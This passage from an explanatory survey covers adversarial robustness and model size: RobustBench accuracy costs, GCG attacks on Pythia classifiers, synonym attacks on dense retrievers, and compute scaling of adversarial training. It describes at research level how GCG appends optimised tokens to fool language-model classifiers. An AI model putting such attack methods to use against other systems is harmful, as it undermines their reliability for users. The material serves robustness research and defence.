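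Lists based on RobustBench can miss this record. For example, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the best ImageNet figure as 62.12%, from a network with the MeanSparse modification.

### The accuracy that robust networks still give up

Madry and colleagues argued that a network with too little capacity has to sacrifice accuracy on unaltered images. The largest robust networks still pay some of this price. In July 2026, Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks on RobustBench with that of ordinary networks. The table gives the average shortfall in percentage points:

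| Dataset and limit | All robust networks, against the best ordinary one | Ten most robust, against the best ordinary one | All robust networks, against an ordinary one of similar design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 12.0 | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 29.5 | 21.2 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 17.9 | 13.1 | 8.5 |

The last column is a fairer measure of how much accuracy robust networks lose, because the best ordinary networks often have a different design and are not limited to the same training data. However, for about half of the robust networks, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary network of the same design and used a related network instead. For example, the previous CIFAR-10 record holder, with 70 layers and 93.25% clean accuracy, appears to lose only 2.1 points, but the comparison is with a 40-layer network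 at 95.34%. An ordinary 70-layer network trained on the same generated images might be more accurate than that.

The loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness has shrunk over time. In Bunzel's sample, the average clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 networks rose from 87.0% for those published in 2019 to 91.4% for those published in 2024. Designs, training data and methods all changed in those years, so the trend does not measure the contribution of capacity.

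### Larger language models as text classifiers

Researchers can compare a far wider range of model sizes in text, where many language models come in families with similar training. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned Pythia models into classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They attacked the classifiers with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a text and improves them one at a time.

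Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the GCG attack fooled the smallest classifier almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task where the model picks the longer of two words, size made no clear difference.

In dense retrieval, training had a similar effect on how regular the trend was. Retrieval models of this kind turn queries and documents into lists of numbers and rank documents by how well the lists match. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, attacked models with between 0.5 and about 82 million parameters by replacing important words in a document with synonyms to push it up the ranking. For models with standard training, the losses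 under attack were too noisy to fit. After adversarial training, they followed

L = (694,000/N)^1.14 + 0.22

with an R² of 0.908, meaning that the curve accounts for about 91% of the variation. By this formula, the loss falls from about 1.7 at 0.5 million parameters to 0.27 at 10 million, but only to 0.22 at 82 million. Further growth would therefore bring almost no benefit within this attack and training set. The fit against the amount of training data was closer, with an R² of 0.995.

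### The computation needed to reach a target

Adversarial training takes more computation per example in a larger model, but a larger model may need fewer examples. Howe and colleagues found both effects, and Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used their published data to measure how they combine. The analysis covers eight Pythia classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. In each round of training, GCG attacked 200 examples, and the model then trained on 1,000 examples, some clean and some attacked. Canale added up the computation, including that used for the attacks, needed to reach the point where GCG with 128 iterations succeeded on at most 10% of texts.

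On spam detection, all 16 runs reached this target, and

computation needed ∝ N^0.60

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large thus needed about four times the computation, but only 38% as many training examples. The computation used to pretrain these models grows in proportion to N, so the relative cost of robustness fell, from about 0.3% of pretraining for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The exponents on three other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49, although the one for comparing word lengths was too uncertain to classify.

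The training schedule differed between model sizes, which may have lowered the estimated exponent. The smallest model was trained for 60 rounds, with attacks that strengthened gradually, while the largest was trained for five. Small models may have seemed to need more training partly because strong attacks were introduced later. For the four smallest models, which shared a schedule, the estimated exponent was 0.25, but the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87.

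The attack used in training mattered more than size. In other runs, the models were trained on texts ending in ten random tokens. No model of any size then reached the 10% target against GCG on any of the four tasks, and the attack's lowest success rates were 15% to 35%. Extra width also hadn't helped Madry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network against PGD.

Even a model trained on GCG attacks that reaches a target level of robustness against a fixed attack can still be vulnerable to a stronger one. Howe and colleagues found that, at every model size they studied, an attacker could offset a doubling of training computation with less than a doubling of attack computation, though this advantage shrank as the models grew.

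### From tokens to pixels

These results cannot test the search claim about PGD, because that claim concerns images, which an attacker can change by small steps in any direction. Text has no intermediate points between one token and another. GCG uses the gradient to estimate how replacing a token would change the loss, but a replacement is a large change, so the estimate can fail for the same reason that an FGSM step can. GCG therefore runs the model on the most promising replacements and keeps the best, combining a gradient attack with search. The synonym attack on retrieval models also makes discrete replacements. If such an attack fails, the cause may be the difficulty of searching through combinations of words, which does not arise when an attacker can vary pixels continuously within fixed limits.

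The threat models also differ. The ten added tokens can be anything, while an ℓ∞ limit keeps every pixel close to its original value, so an exponent measured on text cannot be used to estimate how large an image network should be. N also has a slightly different meaning for the text and image models. The CIFAR-10 networks started from random weights, while the Pythia classifiers and the retrieval models all started from pretrained language models. The larger pretrained models had already learned more about language before adversarial training began, which may account for part of their advantage.

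The text results are more directly relevant to the role of capacity in training. The min-max problem has the same form for tokens as for pixels. The runs with random tokens support the view that a larger model does not make up for a weak training attack. Masked pixel gradients cannot explain this result, since the inputs are tokens.
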